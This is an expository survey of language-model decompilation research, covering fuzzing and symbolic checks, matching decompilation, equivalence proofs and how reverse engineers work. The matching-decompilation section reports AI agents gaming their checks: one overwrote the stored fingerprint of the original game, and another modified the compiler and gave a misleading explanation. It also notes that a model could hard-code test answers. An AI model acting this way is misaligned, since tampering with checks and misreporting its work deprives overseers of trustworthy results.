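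Once a model has revised its code to satisfy particular tests, passing them is weaker evidence of how the code behaves on other inputs. Some loops therefore run the original binary to find new inputs. CHISEL, presented in *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* (2026), needs no supplied tests. It uses a fuzzer, which generates inputs automatically and keeps those that reach new parts of the code.

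*Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) introduces SymDec, which uses symbolic execution to look for differences in behaviour between the original program and the rewritten one. It treats the inputs as unknowns, works out which conditions lead down each path through the two programs, and uses a solver to search for an input that would make their outputs differ. It then runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference. In one example, a function checks whether a request fits in a buffer. The rewritten version adds the request's starting position to its length, but the 32-bit sum wraps round to zero if it gets too large, so an enormous request that the original rejects appears to fit.

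SymDec used the general model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to repair Ghidra's output for 120 functions, each compiled in eight ways. Its final versions passed all ten tests in 97 per cent of cases. In 57 per cent, they also completed the full comparison with no differences found. Most of the remaining cases ran out of time or finished only part of the comparison, so their correctness is unknown. Among the first versions to pass all ten tests, 4.5 per cent had a confirmed difference.

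Decaf uses feedback to choose among versions of a function instead of repairing one. A model writes many versions, Decaf discards those that don't compile, and a second model picks the one whose machine code looks most like the original. With 32 versions, at least one was correct 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for a single version. On optimized, stripped functions from ExeBench, the version Decaf chose passed the tests 84 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the best earlier model.

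Shypula and colleagues also give an example of a plausible mistake by LLM4Decompile. The original function splits a number into two factors. Given 10, it tries pairs until it reaches 5 and 2. LLM4Decompile's version leaves out the check that the two numbers multiply to the input, so it stops early and returns 3 and 3. Given 12, both versions return 4 and 3, so a test that used only 12 would miss the error.

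### One test for eight systems

Decompilers, like naming tools, are hard to compare from their developers' own scores. In October 2026, Kohli and colleagues ran eight systems on the same 500 C functions. They produced 45,000 samples by compiling each function for nine processor architectures (five of them common in small embedded devices), at five optimization levels, with and without names. The readability column below shows how much each system improved on the plain pseudo-code as measured by R2I, an automatic readability score.

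| System | Input | Re-executability (%) | Change in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Pseudo-code, with a repair loop | 58 | +0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | Pseudo-code | 35 | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | Pseudo-code | 33 | +0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, refinement | Pseudo-code | 26 | +0.10 |
| DeGPT | Pseudo-code | 25 | +0.31 |
| SCCDEC | Assembly | 7 | −0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, end-to-end | Assembly | 5 | −0.47 |
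| Nova | Assembly | 3 | −0.29 |

SK2Decompile's score of 33 per cent is less than half its HumanEval score. This test used different functions, most of the processors were new to SK2Decompile, and the pseudo-code came from Ghidra, whereas SK2Decompile was trained on Hex-Rays output. The change of processor lowered the scores of end-to-end systems most, because they read assembly language, which differs for each processor. Refinement systems were less affected because they read Ghidra's pseudo-code, which looks much the same for every processor.

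Stripping the names mainly affected readability and made little difference to how often the best systems' output ran correctly. This supports the idea that structure and names are separate problems, at least for single functions, since a model can translate a loop correctly without knowing that it unpacks a fax.

The repair loop scored highly for correctness but improved readability little. In a separate experiment on 50 C functions, Kohli and colleagues gave a general model one round of compiler errors. Re-executability rose from 47 to 59 per cent, but readability fell by 18 per cent because the model added defensive code to make everything compile.

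To measure how much worse the model does on languages other than C, Kohli and colleagues translated the 50 functions into Go, C++, Fortran, Rust and Ada, compiled the results, and asked the model to recover each function in the language it was compiled from. Before any repair, re-executability was between 1 and 13 per cent, against 47 per cent for C. After one round of repair using compiler errors, it was 16 per cent for Go, 12 for C++, 11 for Fortran and 1 for both Rust and Ada. Most of the recovered C++ and Rust functions compiled, but the test program couldn't call them because they had the wrong arguments or return types.

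Asking for C instead usually worked better, giving figures of 29 per cent for Fortran, 27 for C++, 13 for Ada and 10 for Rust. Go and Rust are difficult partly because the compiler adds a lot of code to their binaries, such as Go's memory management and checks on array positions. The model has to recognise this code and leave it out of the C version.

*Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026) reports a similar outcome for Dart, a language for apps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had ten attempts at each of 175 tasks. It produced code that compiled for 49 per cent of them but solved only four. Far more work has gone into training models and developing decompilers on C, and these results suggest that their success depends heavily on that work.

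### Passing every test and behaving differently

Re-executability counts a function as correct if it passes the supplied tests. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, measured how often that is a mistake. Their tool, Decompile-Diverge, works as follows:

1. It writes a small program that can feed inputs to the original function.
2. A fuzzer runs the original and collects inputs that reach as much of its code as possible.
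3. The tool compiles the decompiled version and runs it on the same inputs.
4. It compares the returned values, the memory that each version wrote, and the global variables.

A single reproducible difference counts as a divergence. The comparison covered eight language-model systems, one of them in two roles, as well as plain Ghidra and Hex-Rays.

On established benchmarks, 12,133 outputs passed every supplied test, but about 600 of them (4.9 per cent) behaved differently from the original program on at least one new input generated by a fuzzer. Most gave a different result without crashing, so a user would have had no warning. The worst case was Nova on HumanEval, where 13 per cent of the outputs that passed the tests diverged. These figures are minimums, because the fuzzer can't try every input.

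Plain decompilers rarely changed a function's behaviour. On HumanEval, 81 per cent of Ghidra's functions and 86 per cent of Hex-Rays's passed the supplied tests, and about 1 per cent behaved differently from the original. Ghidra's score is four times what Tan and colleagues reported, probably largely because this test supplied more of the missing declarations. LLM4Decompile passed slightly more often than Ghidra, at 85 per cent, but 15 per cent of its functions behaved differently from the original.

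The function `decode6` from ExeBench is an example of how this happens. It converts a pixel's number into a position $(x, y)$ in a picture. The picture consists of vertical bands, each six columns wide except the last, which takes the remaining columns. The numbering runs row by row through the first band, then continues in the second.

The inputs $(v, \text{width}, \text{height}) = (100, 16, 8)$ specify pixel 100 in a picture 16 columns wide and 8 rows high. The bands are 6, 6 and 4 columns wide. The first two contain 48 pixels each, numbered 0 to 95, so pixel 100 is in the third. The original function uses the constant 6 to count the pixels in the earlier bands and a separate variable for the width of the current one. SK2Decompile used one variable for both. When the function reaches the last band, that variable changes from 6 to 4, so the calculation treats the earlier bands as four columns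 wide too.

| Step (division rounds down) | Original | SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the two earlier bands | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Position within the last band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| $x$ | 2 × 6 + remainder of 4 ÷ 4 = 12 | 2 × 4 + remainder of 36 ÷ 4 = 8 |
| $y$ | 8 − 1 − 4 ÷ 4 = 6 | 8 − 1 − 36 ÷ 4 = −2 |

The original returns (12, 6), while SK2Decompile's version returns (8, −2), which is outside the picture. SK2Decompile's version passed all ten supplied tests because none of them reaches the last band. It matched the original on 70 of the 100 fuzzed inputs.

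LLM4Decompile's code also passed the ten tests but contained a different mistake. It replaced the division that the original uses to find the band with a multiplication. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but the result of the multiplication can be too large for 64 bits. Its code matched the original on 66 of the 100 inputs. Plain Ghidra and Hex-Rays output kept the original operations and matched on all 100.

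### Library code and security flaws

Liu, Raff and Micinski then tested 291 functions from GitHub libraries, which had no function-level tests. "Builds" is the share that compiled, and "matches" is the share that agreed with the original on every fuzzed input. Sums differ slightly because of rounding.

| System | Input | Builds (%) | Matches (%) | Diverges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Binary | 75 | 74 | 1 |
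| Hex-Rays | Binary | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's output | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| DeGPT-Qwen | Ghidra's output | 74 | 69 | 5 |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays's output | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays's output | 80 | 71 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Assembly | 41 | 28 | 13 |
| AutoDecompiler | Assembly | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting Ghidra's output with LLM4Decompile raised the share of functions that compiled from 75 to 90 per cent but lowered the share that matched the original from 74 to 62 per cent. It repaired 42 functions that had not matched before and broke 77 that had. Ranking the two tools by how often their code compiles would therefore favour LLM4Decompile, even though Ghidra's output was more often correct.

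AutoDecompiler's developers report that 97 per cent of the HumanEval functions produced by their 6.7-billion-parameter end-to-end model compiled and 79 per cent passed the tests. Liu, Raff and Micinski, who say they used published settings, found that only 1 per cent passed on the same benchmark, so harder functions can't explain the difference. The two groups probably prepared the input differently or gave the model different feedback, and a gap this large is a reason for caution about both figures.

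Rewriting can also hide security flaws. Another test used 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities, each paired with an input that crashes the original. In LLM4Decompile's versions of 25 of these functions, the input no longer caused a crash, so an analyst searching the rewritten code for flaws could conclude that such a function was safe. The crash never disappeared in plain Ghidra output, although only 30 per cent of that output compiled.

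### From visible unknowns to inventions

Liu, Raff and Micinski think many of these errors arise when a language model fills in what a decompiler couldn't work out and left visibly unresolved in its output. Ghidra prints `undefined4` for a four-byte value of unknown type, and Hex-Rays might print `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` for whatever is 40 bytes into a record. To produce readable C, the model has to replace these with definite fields, types or function calls, some of which it makes up.

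The researchers counted a field, type or called function as an invention if its name appeared in neither the decompiler's output nor the original source. On the GitHub functions, 53 per cent of compiled outputs with at least one invention diverged from the original, compared with 20 per cent of those without any.

This association doesn't prove that inventions cause the errors. A function that uses complicated records gives a model more to invent, and may also be harder to translate for other reasons. The difference persisted among functions of similar length, but length is only a rough measure of difficulty. A better test would give the model correct type declarations for half of the functions and check whether fewer of those diverged.

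The definition of an invention is also broad. If a field is named `length` in the source and `len` in the model's output, the change counts as an invention, although it is harmless. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 12 per cent of the flagged names referred to things that didn't exist. Most of the others were new names or substitutes for something real, often a standard library function in place of the project's own version.

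Inventions don't explain every divergence either. A fifth of the GitHub outputs without inventions still diverged. SK2Decompile's version of `decode6` has no invented fields, types or calls, but it wrongly treats two numbers as one because both were usually 6.

DeGPT-Qwen improves decompiler output while rewriting less of it than the other refinement systems do. DeGPT uses one prompt to decide what kind of edit a piece of pseudo-code needs, another to propose the edit, and a third to accept or reject it after a check on its meaning. Liu, Raff and Micinski built DeGPT-Qwen by replacing DeGPT's outdated language model with one from the Qwen family. DeGPT-Qwen edits the pseudo-code in place and removed only 16 per cent of Ghidra's placeholder vocabulary, compared with 40 to 98 per cent for the other refinement systems.

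DeGPT-Qwen's results stayed close to Ghidra's. It diverged on 5 per cent of the GitHub functions and preserved every crash in the vulnerable ones. Its output compiled no more often than Ghidra's, so it wouldn't help someone who needs working source code. Light editing may be the better choice for someone who only wants to read the code. In the comparison by Kohli and colleagues, DeGPT improved readability by 0.31, nearly as much as SK2Decompile, although they ran DeGPT with a different language model.

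### Newer models

The newest general model in the fuzzing comparison was GLM-5.2, and no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google were included. GLM-5.2's refined pseudo-code diverged from the original function's behaviour much less often than LLM4Decompile's, but it still diverged on 9 per cent of the GitHub functions, three times as many as the Hex-Rays output it started from.

Liu, Sun and colleagues evaluated GPT-5.6 using only the supplied tests. Working from assembly, it averaged 58 per cent across HumanEval and MBPP, or 59 per cent with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. DeepSeek-V4 averaged 66 per cent from pseudo-code, and 77 per cent with its own coding agent. These scores may be somewhat inflated, since both benchmarks are public and the models could have seen the problems in training. Even so, a general model with no special training for decompilation now does better on HumanEval than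 the specialised LLM4Decompile did in 2024.

The closest evidence for the most capable models of late 2026 comes from agents that analyse whole binaries rather than rewrite single functions. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), stripping the binaries cut the four weakest models' scores by 50 to 71 per cent but did not lower GPT-6-Astra's. This suggests that the strongest models depend much less on surviving names, but it doesn't measure how often functions they rewrite would behave differently from the originals on fuzzed inputs.

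### Rewriting a synthesized program

A language model could also rewrite a synthesized program as ordinary code. It would have fewer gaps to fill than with a binary, and anyone can run both versions on the same inputs.

Replacing an unusual function with a familiar one would still be risky. The run-length decoder's `f12` repeats a value in a list, and a model might rewrite it in Python as `[b] * a`. If `a` is −1, Python returns an empty list, so the two versions behave differently if the synthesized program's `range` function stops with an error instead. This is the same kind of change as calling a standard library function in place of a project's own version.

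Training data is a bigger obstacle. LLM4Decompile learned from millions of pairs, each with a readable version written by a person. A search can synthesize any number of programs, but none come with readable versions. Developers could generate these with a model and keep the ones that behave like the original on fuzzed inputs. That would select for correct behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether the rewritten code makes clear what `f31` is for.

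## Checking a reconstruction: tests, exact matching and proofs of equivalence

A readable version of a binary is useful only if it does what the binary does. Reverse engineers can check this by running tests, comparing compiled bytes, or proving that two programs agree on every input. The stronger checks take more effort or work on fewer programs, and even the strongest doesn't show whether the names are right.

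### Supplied tests

A test pairs an input with the output the program should give. Decompiler researchers usually have tests because they start from programs with public source code. The survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes studies in which researchers put recovered functions back into the original program and ran its test suite. In another study, researchers submitted decompiled code to LeetCode, a website that automatically grades programming exercises. An analyst with only a stripped binary has neither a test suite nor a grader, but can run the binary and the reconstruction on the same inputs and compare the results.

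Suppose the reconstruction is wrong on a share $p$ of inputs. If someone picks $n$ inputs at random, the chance that all of them miss the error is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A set of 300 random tests has a 5 per cent chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of inputs, and will almost certainly miss one that affects one input in a million. Real errors often affect only rare inputs. The mistaken `char` in the fax decoder matters only for runs longer than 127 pixels, and fuzzing exposed differences in about one in twenty outputs that had passed all their supplied tests. Attackers deliberately look for rare inputs, so agreement on typical ones gives little assurance in security work.

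### Repair guided by tests

Failed tests can also show a language model what to fix. *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, from September 2026, applies this to whole command-line programs from Coreutils:

1. Fixed rules add missing declarations and clean up common decompiler artefacts.
2. If the code still doesn't compile, a language model receives the compiler's error messages and tries to repair it, normally for up to three rounds.
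3. Once the program compiles, it has to pass a quick check of basic commands and a selection of Coreutils' official tests.
4. If it fails, the model receives a short summary of the differences and has up to three more rounds.

Of the 13 programs that the method couldn't repair, nine never compiled and four compiled but kept failing tests. The whole experiment used 6.87 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or about 66,000 per program. One program compiled and passed the quick check but failed three of its five official tests until two rounds of repair fixed it.

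A model could pass a test by writing code that recognises it and returns a stored answer. To prevent this, the researchers chose the tests in advance, withheld the complete expected outputs, and searched the repaired code for branches tied to particular tests. But they used the same tests to guide each repair and to judge whether it had succeeded, so a second set, held back until the end, would be a fairer check. The method also needs good tests, which in this case the maintainers of Coreutils had already written.

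### Matching decompilation

In matching decompilation, the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original program. The two programs then behave the same way on every input, because the processor runs the same instructions. The method is popular with fans of old video games, who have recovered matching source code for all of *Super Mario 64*.

Comparing bytes is quick but requires the compiler the original developers used. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes how a developer identified it for *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a Game Boy Advance game from July 2001. Two popular compilers came out too late to be candidates. A third, agbcc, reproduced some simple functions exactly from ordinary C, so the developer adopted it.

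Finding source code that matches is much harder than checking it. A function can behave correctly and still fail to match because the compiler puts one value in a different register. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* describes a 2026 trial in which the same developer tested language models on 60 functions, half from *Sonic Advance 3* and half from the Nintendo 64 game *Animal Forest*. The developer ran conventional tools on each function first, then gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 up to 12 attempts, with compiler errors and a list of mismatched instructions after each failure.

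Over three runs per game, the combined system matched 74 per cent of the functions on average. The outcome was the same in all three runs for 53 functions, and 12 functions never matched. Nearly half of the model's successes came on the first attempt. After three failures, the chance of an eventual match fell to about a quarter. Some failures came from strict time limits and a slow connection to the model, so the system could probably match more than 74 per cent.

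A later test, *Fable 5*, used a more capable Claude model on the same functions. The model matched five of the 12 that Sonnet had never matched, each within three attempts. Each match cost about four times as much.

These figures come from projects that people had already started. The prompts included the types a function was likely to use and up to five similar functions that already had matching source code. Without that help, the model would probably do worse.

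Later functions can also be much harder than early ones. Lewis reports in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that coding agents quickly raised the matched share of *Snowboard Kids 2* from 25 to 58 per cent, but progress stalled at about 75 per cent. One function took 87 attempts. Another has only 86 instructions and is known to compute an inverse square root, yet for months neither Lewis nor the model could match it.

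Even an exact check needs to be protected from tampering by whoever is trying to pass it. When Claude couldn't match one function, it replaced the stored fingerprint of the original game with that of its own version, and Lewis had to undo all the work that followed. In the *Klonoa* project, an agent modified the compiler instead. The developer believed its explanation that the game must have been built with an unknown older version of the compiler, until more experienced people pointed out that ordinary source code would produce a match.

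Machine code found by search was not produced by a compiler, so there may be no ordinary C program that any existing compiler would turn into those exact bytes.

### Proofs of equivalence

Matching rejects harmless differences. A proof of equivalence allows the code to differ as long as

$$P(x) = Q(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where the output includes any changes to memory that the rest of the program can see. Such a proof can cover endlessly many inputs by using induction. For the fax decoder's source and its pseudo-code, it goes roughly like this:

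- Before the loop starts, `filled` and `v4` are both 0, and so are `i` and `v5`.
- Suppose these pairs are equal at the start of some pass through the loop, and the two rows contain the same bytes. Both versions then read the same run, make the same comparison, write the same bytes and add the same length. Everything is still equal at the end of the pass.
- The two versions therefore stay equal for any number of runs, stop at the same point and return the same row.

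*Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) automated this kind of argument. Its tool compares a language model's version of a function with plain decompiler output, which stands in for the binary. Like SymDec, it uses symbolic execution, and it checks that return values, memory and function calls agree. It handled 90 per cent of functions in under a second. On pairs that should have been equivalent, it proved equivalence for 51 per cent of unoptimized functions and 43 to 45 per cent of optimized ones. When it finds no proof, the functions may differ, or the tool may have reached its limits.

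The tool also wrongly accepts some pairs of functions as equivalent, such as one that sets every item in a linked list to 0 and another that sets every item to 1. Such mistakes affected less than 1 per cent of functions in a comparison with unit tests, but they mean that the tool's results are not mathematically guaranteed.

Dramko and colleagues then gave the tool's feedback to GPT-5.5 and let it revise its code. On unoptimized functions, the share that the tool could prove equivalent to the decompiler output rose from 74 to 92 per cent. Some of the gain came from real corrections. In one case, the model restored a function call that made extra checks. Often, though, it copied the decompiler more closely, turning a readable field such as `root->left` back into address arithmetic. The share that the tool could prove equivalent to the original source rose only from 56 to 58 per cent. A check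 on behaviour alone does not reward readable code, since the decompiler's unedited pseudo-code would pass most easily.

*DeCompCert* gives a much stronger guarantee. Ordinary search programs generate candidate source code, and a checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness accepts or rejects it. If the checker accepts the source, every behaviour that the C language defines for it is also a behaviour of the assembly code. The proofs and the rest of the verified system took about 52,100 lines of code, on top of the already verified compiler CompCert.

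Given the exact argument and return types of every function, the decompiler succeeded on all 3,173 program units in the test, most of them single source files. Without those types it succeeded on 59 per cent, or 82 per cent with hints from other tools and longer searches. The results are hard to read because they contain four times as many symbols as the original source and 17 times as many local variable declarations. Accepted results can also contain wrong inferred types. Of the 1,198 accepted units that the researchers could compare with the originals, only 112 had every inferred type right.

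The same work shows a limit of byte matching. On the ARM processors it covers, dividing by zero gives zero, but the C language leaves the result undefined. The expression `x / y` can compile to exactly the original instruction, yet someone who reasons from the source, or compiles it with another compiler, could get a different result when `y` is zero.

### Asking a language model

When an automatic proof fails, as it often does, one can ask a language model whether the two programs are equivalent. The best models are nearly perfect on small, artificial changes. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five edits to short Python programs, with at most one edit that changed behaviour, and Qwen3-235B judged 99.7 per cent of the pairs correctly. But a correct verdict doesn't always mean that the model found the difference. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.7 per cent of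 the pairs correctly, but when the behaviour had changed, it identified the responsible edit only 54.4 per cent of the time.

Programs that different people wrote independently are harder to compare. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on pairs of solutions to programming contest problems. OpenAI's o4-mini recognised 83 per cent of equivalent pairs for the easiest problems and 54 per cent for the hardest. The share of non-equivalent pairs that it wrongly called equivalent rose from 5.5 to 33 per cent. When the researchers asked about 900 pairs three times each, the answer changed for 18 per cent of them.

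The researchers also took 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged and gave them to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models judged the same 19 pairs correctly, and all three models failed on 24. Sun and colleagues had labelled two solutions equivalent if both passed the contest's tests. Of the 72 persistent errors they examined closely, 17 came from problems with the labels.

Wei (2026), in *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization*, tested models on pairs that matched machine code found by a search with code from an ordinary compiler. The best model correctly judged whether the two were equivalent in 84.5 per cent of these pairs, where guessing would give 50. The models dated from April 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

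A safer way to use a model is to have it suggest proof steps and let a separate program check them. Wei asked models for loop invariants, statements that remain true on every pass through a loop, and had a conventional verifier test each one. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof if the verifier is sound.

### What theory rules out

Some limits on these tools are mathematical. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

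Decoding fax rows correctly is such a property. For any program $M$, we can write a new program that runs $M$, throws away the result, and then decodes a fax row. The new program is a correct decoder only if $M$ eventually stops. A procedure that could always recognise a correct decoder could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

Under cryptographers' strictest definition of hiding a program's workings, having the scrambled code helps an efficient reader no more than being able to run it. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that some functions can't be hidden this well. Roughly, their example is a program that contains two secret numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and returns $\beta$ when given $\alpha$. It also accepts other programs as input, and outputs both secrets if the program it receives returns $\beta$ when given $\alpha$.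 Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can therefore learn the secrets by feeding the program to itself, while someone who can only try inputs would have to guess a secret.

A weaker kind of hiding does seem possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a scrambling method $O$ such that, for any two programs $C_0$ and $C_1$ of the same size,

$$C_0(x) = C_1(x) \text{ for all } x \quad \Rightarrow \quad O(C_0) \approx O(C_1)$$

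where $\approx$ means that no efficient procedure can reliably tell the scrambled versions apart. Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013, and in 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai gave a construction based on well-studied cryptographic assumptions. If $C_0$ is a tidy fax decoder and $C_1$ is a convoluted one of equal length, the scrambled code doesn't reveal which of them it came from. Under those assumptions, then, some programs are easy to run but hide their original mechanism from any realistic reader.

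These results don't show how hard typical synthesized code is to read. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but not one that works on most of the programs people meet, or a proof about one particular decoder. The obfuscation results are about special functions and deliberate scrambling. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes programs enormously longer, whereas systems such as DreamCoder favour short ones. Short code can still be cryptic, and only measurements on real synthesized programs can show how often it is.

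### The same bytes with the wrong purpose

Suppose that someone reconstructs the fax decoder as part of a dungeon game:

```c
/* dungeon.c: build one row of the level map */
struct tiles {
    unsigned char count;
    unsigned char kind;     /* 0 = floor, 1 = wall */
};

unsigned char *build_map_row(const struct tiles *t, int n, int columns)
{
    unsigned char *map = malloc(columns);
    int placed = 0;

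    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (placed + t[i].count > columns) {
            puts("row too long");
            free(map);
            return NULL;
        }
        memset(map + placed, t[i].kind, t[i].count);
        placed += t[i].count;
    }
    return map;
}
```

With the same library headers, compiler and settings, this version produces the same stripped bytes as the fax version. It therefore passes every behavioural test and byte comparison, and the proof of equivalence is trivial. But its comments are false and its names describe the wrong program. No check that uses only the compiled result can distinguish the two sources.

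The table compares this mistake with two other changes to the decoder:

| Change | Tests with short runs only | Byte comparison | Proof of equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length declared as `char` | Passes, though wrong | Fails | Fails |
| One loop checks all the runs, then another fills the row | Passes | Fails, though harmless | Possible, but *Faultless* expects the loops to correspond |
| Fax names replaced by dungeon names | Passes | Passes | Passes |

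*Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes a similar case in the *Klonoa* project. Claude saw a number in memory go down whenever the hero was hit and concluded that it counted the "dream stones" he drops, as if the game worked like *Sonic*. But a health counter would go down at the same moments, and the code would compile to the same bytes whether the field was named for dream stones or for health.

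People who do matching decompilation know that identical bytes aren't enough. Willison (2025) quotes Lewis's view that a good match "should look like something an N64-era developer would plausibly have written". A compiler can't judge what a human author would plausibly write. This standard also matters in practice, because Lewis found that awkward matches were poor examples for the model to follow on later functions.

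### Checking a synthesized program

Behaviour can be easier to check for a synthesized program than for a binary. The original is available in a language with defined rules, so nobody has to identify a compiler or trust a decompiler's output as a substitute. The invented function `f31` and the familiar `concatMap` make a good example. Write $g$ for the function that each applies to the items of a list, $x$ for the first item, $xs$ for the rest, and $+\!\!+$ for joining two lists. Expanding the definition of `f31` gives

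$$f_{31}(g, \text{nil}) = \text{nil}, \qquad f_{31}(g, x : xs) = g(x) +\!\!+ f_{31}(g, xs)$$

These are also the two equations that define `concatMap`, so the two functions agree on every finite list, by induction on its length. This proof takes two lines and is stronger evidence than running both functions on some examples.

The search may even produce a proof. Leon proved that its run-length encoder met the specification. Superoptimizers, which search for faster machine code, can also produce proofs. In Wei's example, a superoptimizer found a single processor instruction to replace a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number, with a formal proof that the two are equivalent.

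The only specification for many synthesized programs is a list of examples. A reader can prove that a readable version behaves like the synthesized run-length decoder, even on a negative run length, but if no example includes a negative run length, the specification doesn't determine the correct output. The specification also covers only the whole task, so a reader who proves that `f31` equals `concatMap` can't check that result against a stated purpose for `f31`.

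## How analysts work out what code is for, and how long it takes

A proof of equivalence doesn't show whether code decodes faxes or dungeon maps, so analysts need other ways to find out what code is for. Researchers who watched analysts work found that they read very little of a program closely. They look for clues, make guesses, and test the ones that matter.

### From an overview to a few lines

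For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. Most chose a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated the work on a shared screen, while the interviewer asked why they took each step. The original work had taken from several hours to weeks. Three people used practice programs because their real work was confidential.

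The analysts worked in three phases. They started with an overview of the program, usually by listing its text strings and library calls, and often by running it. One participant ran a trial version of a program and saw a pop-up about limited features. He searched the binary for the pop-up's text, because the code that checked the licence was probably nearby.

The analyst then skims the functions that looked promising. Votipka and colleagues call this sub-component scanning, and use "beacons" to mean recognisable patterns that suggest what code does without line-by-line reading. One malware analyst saw the addresses of several well-known websites, calls that open a network connection, and a check for a non-zero result. These showed that the code tried to contact each site. He had seen other programs do the same thing, so he inferred that the purpose was to find out whether the infected machine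 was online.

In the last phase, focused experimentation, analysts answer a specific question. Thirteen of the 16 analysts ran the program under chosen conditions, most of them in a debugger. A debugger pauses a program and shows what is in its memory. The answer usually raises new questions, so the analyst goes back to scanning.

Nine participants read code line by line, mostly when it was simple or when running it would have taken a lot of preparation. The researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. One participant started reading a short function in a card game but soon noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, one for each card in a deck. After also seeing that a variable called `hold`, a poker term, took values from 0 to 4, he decided he knew enough and moved on.

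Most of these clues exist because a person wrote the program or a compiler translated it. The table shows how many participants used each kind of clue, and which clues the two run-length decoders contain.

| Clue | Participants | Stripped fax decoder | Synthesized decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library calls | 15 | `malloc`, `memset`, `puts`, `free` | Starting functions such as `map` and `fold` |
| Text strings | 15 | "row too long" | None |
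| Control-flow patterns | 13 | A loop with an early exit | Repetition through `map` and `fold` |
| Constants | 11 | Only small ones, such as 2 | None |
| Variable names | 11 | None | None |
| The compiler's choice of instructions | 8 | Signs of which values are arguments | None, since no compiler was involved |

The synthesized decoder is short enough to read in full, so the missing clues matter little. They would matter much more in a library of a thousand invented functions, where a reader has to choose which ones to examine.

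### What experts skip

Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022), in *RE-Mind*, measured exactly which code people read, which interviews can't show. They used a website that displayed assembly code and blurred everything except the basic block under the mouse pointer. They recorded 272 hours of work by 72 people, who had no decompiler or debugger.

Each participant analysed two small C programs, of 146 and 207 lines, and had to describe the input that made each one print a success message. The first was a server that printed the message when a third client connected. The second printed the message when the user had it check a sorted list of at least four numbers. Both programs also contained functions unrelated to the answer.

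Experts took 92 minutes on average for the two programs, and novices took 340. The gap is this large partly because the researchers counted anyone who finished within 172 minutes as an expert. They set that limit to match the time of the slowest person who reported reverse engineering often.

Experts and novices spent their time differently. Of the 155 basic blocks in the two programs, 94 were relevant to the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 blocks, compared with six for the median novice. Experts also dismissed about 22 per cent of blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, compared with 7 per cent for novices. Novices kept returning to code they had already seen, and made an average of 4,326 visits to blocks, against 1,368 for experts.

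Skipping explains only part of the experts' speed. Both groups spent similar shares of their time on irrelevant functions, and experts were also several times faster on the relevant ones. Novices took nearly five times as long as experts to recognise that one function checked that the inputs were whole numbers, probably because experts had seen many functions like it.

The fastest experts did not begin by surveying the code, which seems to conflict with the overview phase that Votipka and colleagues described. The difference in program size may explain this discrepancy. A program of 207 lines hardly needs an overview, but someone facing thousands of functions has to choose where to start. The blurring also made quick glances more awkward than usual.

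### Thinking as the programmer did

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, describes a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Yona told him that reverse engineers rarely aim to turn a whole program back into source code, which is what Nanda had pictured them doing, and that attempting it is "a massive waste of time". An expert starts with strong expectations about what the program probably does and looks for a few bits of information that narrow down the possibilities. If there are eight equally likely explanations, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one.

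One of Yona's examples is a program that asks for a serial number and shows a pop-up if the number is wrong. On Windows, a function called `MessageBoxA` displays such pop-ups. The analyst sets the debugger to pause at every call to it, enters a wrong number, and sees which call runs. The chain of functions that led to that call includes the code that checks the number.

Yona also looks for what Nanda calls motifs, unusual patterns that occur mainly in one kind of code. For example, if a function called by a program's image-handling code does a lot of multiplication with fractional numbers, it is probably decompressing an image. The call alone is weak evidence, but the arithmetic makes the case much stronger.

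Bayes' rule shows how the two clues combine. With invented figures, suppose that one in ten functions called by image-handling code does decompression, and that this kind of arithmetic occurs in 90 per cent of decompression functions and 5 per cent of the others. Writing $D$ for decompression and $A$ for the arithmetic,

$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(\text{not } D \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(A \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} = \frac{0.9}{0.05} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 2$$

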